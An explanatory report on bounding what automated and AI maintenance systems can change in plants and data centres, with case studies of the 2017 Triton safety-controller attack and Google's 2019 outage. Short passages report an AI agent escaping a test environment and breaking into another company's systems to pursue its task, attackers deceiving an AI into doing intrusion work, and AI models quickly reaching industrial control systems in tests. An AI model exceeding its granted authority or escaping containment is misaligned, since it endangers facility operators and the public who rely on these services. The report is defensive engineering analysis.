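# Restricting the authority of automated maintenance systems over critical infrastructure

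## What maintenance systems can do, and how their authority can be limited

Power stations, waterworks, telephone networks and data centres need constant repair, and automated systems do a growing share of it. They install software updates, restart failed computers, adjust plant settings and, in a few places, swap cables. The data centres that run AI still depend on people for much of their physical repair. A system with enough access to repair a facility can usually also stop or damage it. The problem is how to limit the system's maintenance authority, which is the set of changes that a person or machine is both permitted and able to make to a facility to keep it working.

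A pump at a waterworks may stop responding because of a fault in its programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment according to a stored program. Switching the controller from RUN to STOP and back can fix such a fault. The manual for Siemens's S7-1500 controllers describes what each level of access allows (Siemens, 2023). Operator access covers the pump's ordinary controls but not switching between RUN and STOP. Read access, the next level, also allows viewing the stored program and, as the manual's list of restrictions implies, switching between RUN and STOP. Full access also allows loading a new program, hardware settings and firmware, the built-in software that runs the device.

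So the restart needs only the middle level. If it fails, the obvious next steps are to reload the program or update the firmware, and both require full access. A repair system that has to finish the job without calling anyone needs full access from the start, and with it could load a program that runs the pump dry. It could also change who has access to the controller, because the access rights are part of the configuration that a full-access user loads. On recent firmware, that user can load a new list of users and rights while the controller keeps running.

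### The layers of control

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its layers in a 2023 guide to OT security. At the lowest layer, a sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC). The PLC compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to the pump motor. A supervisory computer collects readings from many such sites, shows them to operators on a screen and sends new set points to the PLCs. An engineering workstation holds the software for programming the PLCs. Many field sites also have a remote link, often a separate modem, for diagnosis and repair. *Remote Access Best Practices*, from the security training organisation SANS, explains that a plant that needs equipment checked or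 reprogrammed would much rather have the vendor's technician connect remotely than fly one in.

In their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) number these layers from level 0 (sensors and motors) to level 5 (the company's business network). Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3, and large language models in the business levels above them.

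A data network is arranged similarly. Routers carry the traffic, and a control plane determines where they send it. A control plane is the part of a network or computing system that configures and directs the rest. Maintenance commands go through it, so a single command can reach every router.

Maintenance access often allows more than operator access because an operator works within the control program, while a maintainer can change it. An operator may raise a tank's target level from three metres to four, but a well-designed program will reject nine. Someone at the engineering workstation can delete that limit and move the alarm threshold as well. MITRE ATT&CK's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks and defences, recommends reserving restarts, mode changes, parameter edits and program downloads for particular users, such as engineers and field technicians.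 These functions are roughly what a maintenance system needs to perform, and the catalogue also lists each of them as an attack technique.

Many dangerous plants also have a safety system, a separate controller whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when readings cross set limits. According to NIST, designers traditionally kept it physically apart from the ordinary controls, but some newer products let the two communicate.

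### Three threats

Limits on a maintenance system's authority have to work despite accidental faults, an intruder who takes control of the system, or an AI that deliberately misuses its access.

Accidental failures are the best documented. The automation chapter of Google's engineering handbook describes a very large storage cluster whose machines left their first disk unused to improve speed. A year later, an automated system took the unused first disk to mean that a machine was empty, and wiped the whole cluster. The data survived because there were copies elsewhere.

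An intruder who takes over a repair system can do anything the system is permitted to do, and will choose the most harmful use of that authority. Intrusion is a current threat. Control Design's *Beyond the air gap* reports that in July 2026 CISA urged all critical facilities to take exposed control devices off the internet, and that attackers had targeted, among other devices, cellular modems that may not appear in a site's own records.

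There is less evidence for the third threat. In the main case, also from July 2026, an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions over several days. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory discusses the incident in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) and stresses that the agent was still pursuing the task its developers had set. The incident is therefore good evidence that an AI will exceed its authority to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence for an AI with hostile plans of its own. The difference may not matter much to whoever designs the limit, since either kind of system will look for a way round it.

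That search distinguishes the other two threats from an honest fault. A check that fails on one command in a million is probably good enough against accidents, but it gives very little protection against an opponent who can find that command. An AI repair system also starts out inside the facility with valid credentials, so there is no break-in to detect. It does not face the deterrent that a human technician does. DeBardeleben points out that engineers can retrain or switch off a model, but the model has no career to lose when it chooses an action.

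The threats can combine. Burak Oktenli, writing on military systems for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describes an intrusion in which attackers got an AI model to do most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organisations by telling it falsely that it was running an authorised defensive exercise.

### The dimensions of authority

The traditional remedy is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. According to Google's handbook, the company's engineers once needed unrestricted rights on many machines to run most maintenance commands. The company worried about intruders, so it replaced this access with small server programs that accept specific requests, check who sent them, and log the sender, the details and the result. An engineer could then be allowed to install software without also being allowed to read other programs' logs.

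A list of permitted actions limits only one of several dimensions of a system's authority. A system that maintains pumps may need, at a minimum, permission to restart them, but that permission alone would let it restart every pump in the works over and over. NIST warns that rebooting is usually not an acceptable remedy in operational technology (OT), because many processes run continuously and operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

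| Dimension | What it settles | Example for a pump-repair system |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Which machines it can reach | 20 pump controllers, no safety system |
| Actions | Which changes it can make | Restart only, no new programs or firmware |
| Size | How much it can change at once | At most four pumps down together |
| Rate | How often it can act | Two restarts per pump per hour |
| Time | When it can act | Never during the morning peak |
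| Revocation | Who can stop it | The duty operator, from a switch on site |
| Control of the limits | Who can alter the rows above | Two engineers jointly, never the repair system |

Bounded authority means maintenance authority with fixed limits on targets, actions, size, rate and time that the machine cannot change. If the machine can change them, the limits are only default settings, as with the PLC user who can load a new list of rights. The limits on targets and size together determine the blast radius, which is how much equipment or service one wrong action can affect. For revocation, MITRE ATT&CK recommends giving people on site priority over remote sessions and the authority to take back control from them.

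Size and rate also matter because, as Oktenli observes, a harmful operation can consist of steps that each look permissible, so a control that judges each step separately will miss the harm. A cap on the running total catches some of these sequences, but not a slow one that stays under the cap. How tightly to set the limit in each row depends on the stakes. DeBardeleben's rule is that trust should scale with what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo.

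### Four places to enforce a limit

An enforcement point is the place where a limit takes effect. Each of the four assumes that something in particular is trustworthy.

A limit inside the repair system depends on the system's logic and its picture of the world being sound. Such a limit failed at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in October 2025, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Three copies of a program updated the internet address records that customers use to reach a database service. Before applying a new set of records, each copy checked once that the set was newer than the one in force. One copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it wrote the records, and it replaced newer records with old ones. Another copy then deleted the old set as obsolete, which left the service with no address. This failure was an accident, and an internal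 limit is even weaker against the other two threats, because whoever controls the machine also controls the limit, and safeguards inside an AI model, as Oktenli puts it, share the model's blind spots.

Relying on a separate checker means assuming that it works, that every command passes through it, and that nobody has compromised it along with the repair system. DeBardeleben argues for this separation, saying that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. A separate checker can still fail, as one did at Facebook (2021). During routine maintenance of the network that joins the company's data centres, a command meant to assess spare capacity took down every connection. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. A safety system is also a separate checker, but it measures the plant instead of reading commands,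 so it can catch a dangerous state whatever caused it.

A limit enforced by the equipment that receives a command depends on that equipment's software being sound and on people configuring it correctly. On the S7-1500, staff can use the controller's display to block logins while its mode selector is at RUN, and the controller then refuses even the correct password. Many other PLCs have a key switch. Efficient Plant's *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* explains that nobody can modify the controller, locally or over the network, while the key is in the Run position, but they can while it is in the Program position. NIST recommends keeping the key in Run unless someone is actively programming. When these locks allow changes, they allow bad ones as well as good ones. Siemens notes that its access levels do not restrict communication between controllers, except at the strictest setting, so a compromised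 controller might still get through to another.

Physical design relies least on assumptions about software. A pump too weak to burst a pipe cannot do so whatever program runs it, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of commands from the control room. This protection depends on engineers having foreseen the hazard and calculated correctly, and on nobody having altered the equipment since. It does not cover every failure, because pipework that prevents excess pressure still cannot keep water flowing when the pump is off.

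### An upper bound on harm

If the limits hold, a ceiling on the damage follows from four numbers:

harm ≤ machines affected × actions per machine per hour × hours until someone stops them × harm per action

Suppose the repair system in the table starts restarting pumps for no reason. It can reach 20 pumps and restart each one twice an hour, each restart stops a pump for five minutes, and the night operator takes three hours to stop the system. The ceiling on lost pumping is 20 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 600 minutes, or 10 of the 60 pump-hours that the works would otherwise have delivered. This figure doesn't depend on why the system misbehaves, so it covers a fault, an intruder and a disloyal AI alike. An alarm that cuts the response time to one hour would lower the ceiling to 200 minutes without reducing the repair system's authority.

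The calculation is reliable only if its last factor is the harm from the worst single action the system can take. For restarts, that is five minutes of downtime. For a system that can load firmware, it may be a ruined controller, and then neither the rate limit nor a quick response from the operator offers much protection, as when Google's storage cluster lost its data in an instant.

The first factor doesn't account for cascading failures, in which harm spreads to machines that the repair system never touched. At Amazon, one deletion removed a service's address, which operators restored within about two hours and forty minutes. By then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it failed under the load of registering them again. A backlog of network settings then made health checks fail on working equipment, and automation took that equipment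 out of service until engineers turned the automation off. The disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS later announced a "velocity control", which caps how much capacity one load balancer (a service that spreads traffic over many servers) can remove when health checks fail. NIST gives a hypothetical example from physical infrastructure, in which losing one radio network could take a large generator offline and lead to a blackout that affects refineries and water treatment.

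A maintenance system's actions can affect how long it takes to stop it. Facebook's faulty command also cut the connections its engineers would normally have used to reach the data centres, and disabled many of the tools they would have used to find the cause. An intruder can delay operators deliberately by sending them false readings. A careful estimate of the hours until someone stops the system should assume that the system's own actions will hinder the response.

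### Too little authority and too much

Giving the repair system almost nothing to do would shrink every factor, but faults would go unrepaired. Google reports that many of its services could not last long without automation. Staff took 30 to 90 minutes to switch one group of its databases to a backup, but the switch had to take less than 30 seconds. An automated replacement met that target 95% of the time. According to the handbook, there is no sense in making a person press a button marked "Allow system to continue to run". But in 2019, Google's maintenance automation shut down network control software at several sites at once. A repair system with too much authority becomes a means of controlling the facility.

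Some proposals vary a system's authority with the task. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes letting AI act alone where people are physically too slow, as in balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. In predictive maintenance, a person would supervise the system and could interrupt it. To restore service after a failure, the system would need approval first, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits. The scheme is plausible but untested, and a restoration that is both urgent and risky is a hard case that falls between its categories. In a YouTube outage that Google describes, a risky attempt to shed load did not fix the problem and set off a cascading failure. Google concluded that the risk of a repair should match the severity of the fault.

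Oktenli proposes that weapons abort whenever authorisation fails to arrive in time, which leaves the target unharmed. This default is poorly suited to maintenance, because a broken pump stays broken if the repair system does nothing.

Facebook's restrictions slowed its recovery. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, get through physical security, and then work on routers designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. A waterworks might decide differently. If its staff block remote logins on the pump controller, an intruder with a stolen password cannot reprogram the pump, but the repair system cannot restart it either until somebody drives to the site.

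## Physical locks on safety controllers: the Saudi petrochemical plant of 2017

In 2017 intruders tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down. Security researchers call the intruders' software Triton, Trisis or HatMan. The safety controllers had a key switch to prevent unauthorised reprogramming, but somebody had left the key in the position that allows reprogramming. The manufacturer and several security bodies then told other plants to turn the key out of that position. The advice was sound, but turning the key gives less protection than it appears to because of how the switch works.

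Press reports summarised in Wikipedia's *Triton (malware)* are the source for identifying the site as a Saudi petrochemical plant, though some described a power station instead. FireEye, the security company whose Mandiant team investigated, was less specific. Security Boulevard's *New Triton Malware Framework Attacks Critical Infrastructure* (2017) describes the site only as a critical infrastructure organisation.

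### How the plant came to shut down

The safety controllers, which shut the process down when readings become dangerous, were Tricons, from Schneider Electric's Triconex range. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) explains that engineers plan how such a controller will fail, so that a breakdown leaves the plant in a predictable state. A Tricon has three main processors that run the same program in parallel and vote.

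Someone who controls the safety system can stop the plant or prevent it from stopping when it should. To cause an explosion, they would also need something to go wrong in the plant's process. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had developed another component for that purpose, but none had been found by 2019.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* reports that the intruders moved through the organisation's office network and then its operational technology (OT) network to reach the safety system. The last step should have been difficult, but Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* points out that the plant had connected the safety system to the OT network, against standard practice. The US government attributes the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

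FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers had not intended the shutdown and were still working on a way to cause physical damage. In its account, quoted in Packet Storm's *Hackers use Triton malware to shut down plant, industrial systems*, the redundant processors compared their program code, the check failed, and the controllers began a safe shutdown.

Schneider Electric said in a statement carried by SecurityWeek that its system had responded appropriately and that neither the customer nor the environment had been harmed. That is true, but it is weak evidence that the system could withstand an attack. Comparing the three processors is a good way to catch one that differs from the others, but it would probably have missed a harmful change that reached all three intact. The failed attack did not stop the group, which FireEye later found at a second facility.

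### What the key was for

Invensys, which made the Tricon before Schneider Electric, described the switch's four positions to the US nuclear regulator in *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010).

| Key position | Effect |
|---|---|
| RUN | Outside computers can read data but change nothing |
| REMOTE | They can also change those program variables that the designers marked as writable |
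| PROGRAM | An engineering workstation can load a new program |
| STOP | The safety program stops running |

RUN is the normal position, and staff are meant to remove the key and store it securely. In effect, this one key sets the maintenance authority of every computer on the network.

Using the switch as intended takes several steps. Invensys' *Tricon Applications In Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems* (2012) describes how a nuclear plant would change the program. A technician gets the keys to the cabinet and the chassis, enters a password to open the current program, connects the workstation to the controller by hand, and turns the switch to PROGRAM. Invensys expected plants to take the affected safety channel out of service first. That also has a drawback, since Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* acknowledges that bypassing a safety function for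 maintenance or repair increases the risk to the plant.

Leaving the key at PROGRAM saves engineers most trips to the controller, because they can change its program from their desks. Anyone who takes over an engineer's computer can also change the program. Convenience is the most likely reason the key was at PROGRAM in 2017.

### Would turning the key have been enough?

Schneider Electric told customers that the malware could deliver its payload only with the key switch at PROGRAM. CISA reached the same conclusion in an advisory, and Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware is Bold and Important* confirms that the key had been left in that position. The attack as built would therefore have failed against an uninfected controller with its key at RUN.

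The key would not necessarily have kept these intruders out for good. CISA found that once they had compromised a controller, it accepted their commands whatever the position of the key, including RUN. Following the advice after an infection would still have left the controller open to their commands. Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a blog on the regulation of chemical plants, concluded that the malware "bypasses one of the primary protections" of a safety system. That is correct for an infected controller but too strong for a clean one.

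The key also has to be turned to PROGRAM occasionally for legitimate work. Suppose engineers do this four times a year, for two hours each time. The controller can then be reprogrammed for 8 hours a year, or about 0.1% of the time. A stray command sent at a random moment is roughly a thousand times less likely to get through than if the key had stayed at PROGRAM all year. The key gives much less protection against an intruder on the safety network, who can wait for the next session. If the sessions are evenly spaced, the average wait is about six weeks. CISA inferred from the malware's construction that its makers had spent a long time developing it, so a six-week wait would probably not have discouraged them.

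An automated repair system might not have to wait, because staff would turn the key for it whenever a repair included loading a new program. The Tricon's other protections were not effective substitutes for the key. CISA notes that the controller's access lists recognised computers by network address, so an attacker could use the authorised workstation. Later models check a digital signature, but the certificates needed for signing are on the same workstation.

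The key is much more useful if somebody notices when it moves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is at PROGRAM. Operators can then see when a key has been left in the wrong position overnight, and staff know which hours to check for unexpected changes, although they still need a trustworthy way to check.

### A lock that software reads

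Nobody could turn the Tricon's metal key over a network, but software enforced the restriction that the key set. According to Invensys, each of the three processors read the key's position as a two-digit binary number, 10 for RUN and 01 for PROGRAM. The processors voted on the number and then applied the corresponding rules. Voting protects against a worn contact or a single bad input, but not against altered software, which can read the position correctly and still accept a command that the position should block.

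The alternative is to put a switch in the path of the command. When the switch is at RUN, its contacts are open, so the signal can't reach the controller. A compromised program on the sending side can't close them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for this in guidance that Invensys reproduced in its 2012 filing. Under the guidance, changes to safety software during operation should be prevented by unplugging the cable, or by a key switch that either opens the data circuit or blocks it with "hardwired logic". One example of such logic is an electronic AND gate, which contains no software or firmware. One input comes from the switch and the other carries the data, and data appears at the output only while the switch input is on. The NRC does not accept arrangements that rely on software to make the disconnection.

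By that standard the Tricon's switch fell short, and the regulator had this on file five years before the attack. Invensys had called the switch "a physical interlock" and recorded no deviation from the guidance. But in its comments on the regulator's draft evaluation, the company asked for the text to say that the switch "does not provide a physical disconnect" and instead sets two bits in software. The NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* shows that the staff accepted the change. The company also asked for the text to say that plant procedures should "control", rather than "prevent", the connection of a programming workstation during operation. The staff accepted that too, and would review those procedures when a particular plant applied to use the equipment.

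The NRC approved version 10 of the Tricon for reactor safety systems in April 2012 (Control Global, *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10*, 2012). The malware affected early releases of version 10 firmware. Approval was not necessarily a mistake, since a nuclear plant would surround the controller with locked cabinets, alarms and procedures that the Saudi plant may not have had. But it made protection depend on people following procedures instead of on a circuit, and people can fail to follow them, for example by leaving a key in the wrong position.

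Firmware updates show the same weakness more clearly. Invensys required technicians to remove a module from the chassis before updating its firmware, using tools that it did not sell to customers. Even this strict physical requirement covered only the official update method. CISA found that the malware could alter the copy of the firmware running in the controller's memory while the module was still in place. A full reset would erase the alteration, but this helps only a plant that knows it has been infected.

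Triton was one reason to doubt the protection given by the RUN position, and defects in the module that connects the Tricon to a network were another. *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020), by the industrial security company Dragos, reported that an attacker could use these defects to disrupt the safety system's service or prepare a later change to its logic, even with the key at RUN. Dragos thought that other manufacturers' safety controllers with add-on network modules were likely to have similar problems. A switch that cut off all incoming traffic would have blocked network attacks of this sort, but it would also have blocked requests for data.

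The NRC guidance limits what a maintenance workstation can change, as well as when. Nuclear plants divide their safety equipment into redundant divisions, so that if one fails, the others still protect the reactor. A workstation should be physically restricted from changing more than one division at a time. Even a fully compromised repair system could then affect only one division per visit, provided that somebody checks that division before connecting the system to the next. This seems to be the part of the guidance most worth copying for automated maintenance, because it doesn't depend on the repair system being trustworthy or the key staying at RUN.

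### The declining value of obscurity

Triton worked on one model of controller with a narrow range of firmware versions, and its makers had to learn a communication protocol that the manufacturer had never published. Such difficulties have protected many plants that never planned on them, but they are now a much weaker defence. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory, and in one case went from the network's edge to its control systems in just over 16 minutes. A plant can no longer count on unusual equipment to give it months of warning, but a lock that physically breaks a circuit works equally well however much an attacker knows about the equipment.

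### Links that carry data one way

Disconnecting a safety controller completely prevents engineers elsewhere from seeing what it is doing. A data diode solves this by letting data out but not in. In a common design, an optical fibre runs from a transmitter on the protected side to a receiver on the outer side. The link has no hardware for sending data the other way, so no command or software fault can reverse the flow.

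The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, on cyber security at nuclear plants, describes a layered network with safety equipment in the most protected layer. Data may flow outward from that layer, but computers in less protected layers may not open a connection inward. The Saudi intruders moved inward, which this design forbids. A data diode at the last boundary would have blocked that route even with the key at PROGRAM.

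Isolation would not have stopped somebody from carrying the malware across. Engineers still have to bring program changes to an isolated network, usually on a laptop or a USB drive. The Canadian advice includes scanning such media before use and keeping laptops that have been on other networks off the isolated one until staff have cleaned them. Isolation replaces a permanent connection with an occasional one, whose safety depends on people's habits. If a repair system prepares the files on the laptop, the protection depends on how well those files are inspected.

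The main drawback is that remote repair becomes impossible. A manufacturer's engineer, or an AI diagnosing faults from outside, can watch a processor fail and recommend a replacement but cannot restart anything. Someone has to travel to the site, and if it is hard to reach, the fault may last for days. The sending equipment also gets no acknowledgement, so it has to repeat its data or some of it will be lost.

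How much a one-way link disrupts operation depends on how often the equipment needs instructions from outside. Invensys told the NRC that most safety applications would not require outside computers to write to the controller while the reactor was producing power, so the link removes very little that a reactor's safety system uses daily. At a pumping station that receives new set points every hour, the link would block those set points as well as attacks, stopping normal operation. Diodes therefore suit safety systems much better than the control systems beside them. Manufacturers' remote access remains common because blocking it would cause the same kind of disruption.

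### Mechanical limits

If intruders had disabled both the safety system and the ordinary controls, the Saudi plant would have had to rely on its physical equipment for protection. Security Affairs quotes a description of this final line of defence that includes rupture discs. These are thin plates with no network connection or maintenance mode, and they burst at a set pressure to release whatever is behind them.

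Cyber-informed engineering, a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory, starts from that idea. Engineers assume that an attacker already has access to the digital systems, then change the physical design so that the worst available command does only tolerable damage. In *AI Guardrails #3*, Bochman, who helped develop the method, applies it to AI in waterworks and proposes that a utility identify every critical function an AI can influence and ask what physical control would prevent a catastrophe if the AI were wrong. These controls should make even the worst recommendation survivable without anyone intervening. For example, a relief valve limits pressure, a check valve prevents water from flowing backwards, and a dosing pump can have a maximum feed rate that no algorithm can exceed.

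Bochman offers this as a design principle and gives no measurements of how well it has worked in AI-controlled plants. Such measurements are hardly needed for pressure, since relief valves don't accept commands. Chemical dosing is harder to restrict this way, because a fixed limit has to allow the largest dose the plant ever legitimately needs.

A waterworks that adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre and treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour at its busiest needs a pump that can deliver 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. If the flow falls to 200 cubic metres an hour at night, the same pump at full speed would produce 10 milligrams per litre, five times the intended dose, without exceeding its mechanical limit. Installing two half-size pumps and closing a hand valve on one of them each evening would reduce the worst case to 5 milligrams per litre. But someone would have to visit every evening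 and every morning, and sooner or later a tired operator would leave the valve open, much as somebody at the Saudi plant left the key at PROGRAM.

Mechanical limits work best where the safe maximum rarely changes. They are also expensive to alter, since raising a limit may mean replacing a pump or a valve instead of editing a number. The need to replace hardware is part of the protection, because it keeps a repair system from quietly raising the limit.

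Bochman would combine these limits with keeping utilities able to run their systems by hand, which many water utilities can still do but much of the electricity sector no longer can. The proposed drills are a day without the supervisory computers, a week without power and a month without AI. They take staff time and reduce efficiency somewhat, but without that practice a utility may be unable to switch off a repair system it no longer trusts.

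## Data-centre maintenance automation: Google's outage of 2019

On 2 June 2019 a program that scheduled maintenance in Google's data centres shut down the software controlling the company's network at several sites at once. Customers of Google's cloud service in four regions lost access to their machines for up to four hours and 25 minutes. No intruder was involved, and the program had valid permission to stop other software for maintenance. Google ran several independent copies of the network control software in case some failed. But the limits on the maintenance program consisted of software and settings, with no physical control like the Tricon's key.

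### How maintenance at one site reached the others

Google Cloud (2019) published a full incident report four days after the outage. Google divides its machines into clusters, each with its own management software that assigns running programs, called jobs, to machines. The network's control plane also runs as jobs. At each location, several separate copies of the cluster manager control these jobs, so the network keeps its full capacity if one manager fails.

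Work on the power supply or the network often requires taking machines out of use. When such a maintenance event starts, the automation either moves the affected jobs to other machines or stops them and restarts them afterwards, depending on each job's label. These events are common across Google but rare at any single location, so a wrong label can probably go unnoticed for a long time.

Two configuration faults and a software bug combined on 2 June. The network control jobs in the affected regions were configured to stop during a maintenance event, and the cluster managers running those jobs were marked as eligible for a particular, fairly rare type of event. Google Cloud calls both settings normally benign. But a bug in the program that starts maintenance events let it stop several independent clusters at once, even in different places. Without the bug, the two settings would probably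 have stopped the control software in only one cluster, and the copies in other clusters would have kept running.

Maintenance began at one location at 11:45 Pacific time. The automation listed the jobs to stop there, including the clusters that ran network control. Those clusters also contained control jobs in other locations, so the automation stopped those jobs too.

*CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by engineers at Google and researchers at the University of Illinois, traces the spread to a single job controller that managed several network control domains. Google had kept the switches, control servers and control programs of different sites separate, but had overlooked the job controller, which started and stopped those programs. This arrangement broke a rule, given in *Orion* (Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, 2021) for Google's network control software, that one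 failure in network control should affect no more than one physical domain.

### The course of the outage

The incident report contains several start and end times. Its heading lists 11:45 to 15:40, a status update put the end at 16:00, and the narrative ends at 16:10. Google Cloud also recorded lost data from 11:38, seven minutes before the event that caused the outage, and did not explain the difference. The table uses the narrative's times, which match the longest duration that Google Cloud gives.

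| Pacific time | Event | Minutes elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance starts and the automation stops the control jobs | 0 |
| 11:47–11:49 | Users start to notice, and engineers receive an alert | 2–4 |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the automation | 76 |
| 14:03 | A rebuilt configuration starts to go out | 138 |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return | 214 |
| 16:10 | Full service | 265 |

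Engineers halted the automation after 76 minutes, but the outage lasted another 189 minutes, or 71% of the total. A worst-case estimate that counted only the time until the automation was halted would have missed most of the harm. Recovery was slow mainly because configuration data was lost when every copy of the control plane in several locations stopped, and Google had to rebuild and redistribute it.

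Customers could not reach four regions: Northern Virginia, Los Angeles, Montréal and São Paulo. Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, returned errors for 96.2% of requests in Los Angeles, 79.3% in São Paulo, 62.4% in Northern Virginia and 43.4% in Montréal. In South Carolina, the network lost up to a third of data packets for about 40 minutes, but the storage error rate averaged only 1.7%. The congestion did not affect regions in Europe and Asia.

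Services that could run from another location were disrupted much less. *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (Sloss, 2019), published the day after the outage, reported that Google Search had slowed only briefly and that YouTube had lost 2.5% of its views for one hour. About 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had trouble with their accounts.

### Why "fail static" bought only minutes

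Google had designed its network to fail static, meaning that the switches would keep forwarding data on the last good settings if the network lost its control system. Google Cloud reports that the network ran normally for several minutes, although the first users noticed trouble after two. Then the routes between some of the affected sites disappeared.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. Liu and colleagues explain that two neighbours also exchange regular keep-alive messages, and that after three missed messages each treats the other as failed and withdraws the routes through it. This rule suits a traditional router, where the same box sends the messages and carries the traffic. At Google, separate servers sent the messages. When the automation stopped the jobs on those servers, the messages ceased, and neighbouring equipment withdrew routes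 through switches that still worked. If the messages are sent once a minute, a common setting, the routes are withdrawn after three minutes, which is about how long Google's network kept working.

So a system can fail static only if the systems connected to it keep working with it after it stops communicating. For example, a pump that holds its last set point would be no use if the supervisory computer isolated every pump that stopped reporting.

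Google promised to make the network keep working for longer during a failure, and Liu and colleagues describe how it did so. The border routers now keep a second set of routes, which rarely changes, to use when the BGP routes disappear. Traffic may take a worse path but usually arrives. When a software bug later indirectly caused the withdrawal of a block of addresses, the fallback routes kept traffic flowing. No one has proved that mixing the two kinds of route can never send traffic round in a loop, though Google has not seen this happen.

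When Google's controller loses contact with a switch, continuing to send traffic through it is sometimes the wrong choice, because the switch may really be broken. Ferguson and colleagues describe a rule based on how much capacity is at stake. If only a few switches go silent, the controller routes traffic around them, since this removes little capacity. If avoiding all the silent switches would remove a large part of the network, the controller leaves the traffic where it is, because a fault in the control connection is more likely than so many switches having failed at once. In their experience, this second response is fairly common and almost always appropriate. The rule would suit many kinds of maintenance automation, including any system that removes equipment for failing a health check.

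### The repair tools used the same network

The affected regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity, and the rest could not carry all the traffic. Google's monitoring and repair tools competed with other traffic for the remaining capacity. Sloss reports that engineers noticed the problem within seconds and soon knew why the network was congested, but that the congestion slowed their attempts to restore the right configuration. Google aimed to diagnose and correct such faults within a few minutes.

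Google had backup plans for losing the tools, but they worked slowly. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities built to survive the worst failures, while others lowered the priority of less important traffic to free capacity. The damage to the tools also made it hard to tell which customers had lost service. One protective feature prolonged the outage. The control software for private customer connections had entered a fail-safe state, which guards existing connections against incorrect changes, and engineers had to bring it out of that state in three regions. Those connections returned at 16:30, 20 minutes after the outage officially ended.

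### A refusal "regardless of origin"

Google Cloud switched off the maintenance automation and promised to keep it off until it had safeguards against sending requests to stop jobs in several places at once. The company also promised to change the cluster management software, which receives the requests, so that it "rejects such requests regardless of origin".

The second change, enforcing the limit in the cluster manager, is more useful because a limit in the sender protects only against that sender. Suppose that twelve programs can ask a cluster manager to stop jobs, that each has its own one-site limit, and that each limit has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 11%. If the cluster manager applies the limit itself, a bad request from any of the twelve gets through only when the manager's check fails, which we can also assume has a 1% chance.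 With limits in both places, the chance falls to about 0.1% if the failures are independent. They often aren't, because the same engineers may have written both checks, or both checks may read the same faulty configuration.

The receiving software can also refuse a wrong request without determining why it is wrong. It would refuse the request whether it came from a bug, a mistyped command or an intruder with the maintenance program's credentials, unless the intruder could also alter the cluster manager.

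However, two of the three faults in 2019 were already on the side receiving maintenance requests. The network control jobs had the wrong labels for how the automation should treat them. Google committed to fixing this by making the network control software reject that type of maintenance request. A general refusal in the cluster manager should hold even when someone mislabels a job, which makes it more reliable than a setting that people must get right thousands of times.

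Having each site refuse any request that names several sites has another weakness, which better settings cannot fix. If a faulty program sends ten sites one request each, every site receives what looks like ordinary maintenance and carries it out. Catching this requires a system that counts requests across all the sites.

### Counting across the whole network

Google's CAPA, short for "containment and prevention architecture", is a layer of software between the programs that plan maintenance and the equipment. Before changing a switch, a program must send CAPA a request to drain it, which means moving its traffic elsewhere. CAPA checks that the program has permission, that the change is within fleet-wide limits, and that the network is healthy. It then drains the equipment in steps and can reverse a partly finished drain if something goes wrong. It accepts the change itself only after the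 drain is complete.

A drain also has to leave enough capacity. Most parts of the network have four independent sections, of which three can carry the load. If one section is out for an upgrade or because of a breakdown, a request to drain a second must wait. The limit therefore becomes stricter automatically when breakdowns have already weakened the network. Google can also limit the rate of operations, for example by requiring at least 15 minutes between operations on successive sections.

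CAPA is a separate checker, but planning programs cannot bypass it because switches and control servers accept management commands only from CAPA. The control software in one data centre also cannot send commands that change another. Liu and colleagues add that Google is giving each domain its own cryptographic credentials so that these boundaries also hold during a security incident.

Human approval could not replace such a layer, because the average cluster network undergoes a hardware repair every 35 minutes, besides upgrades and expansions.

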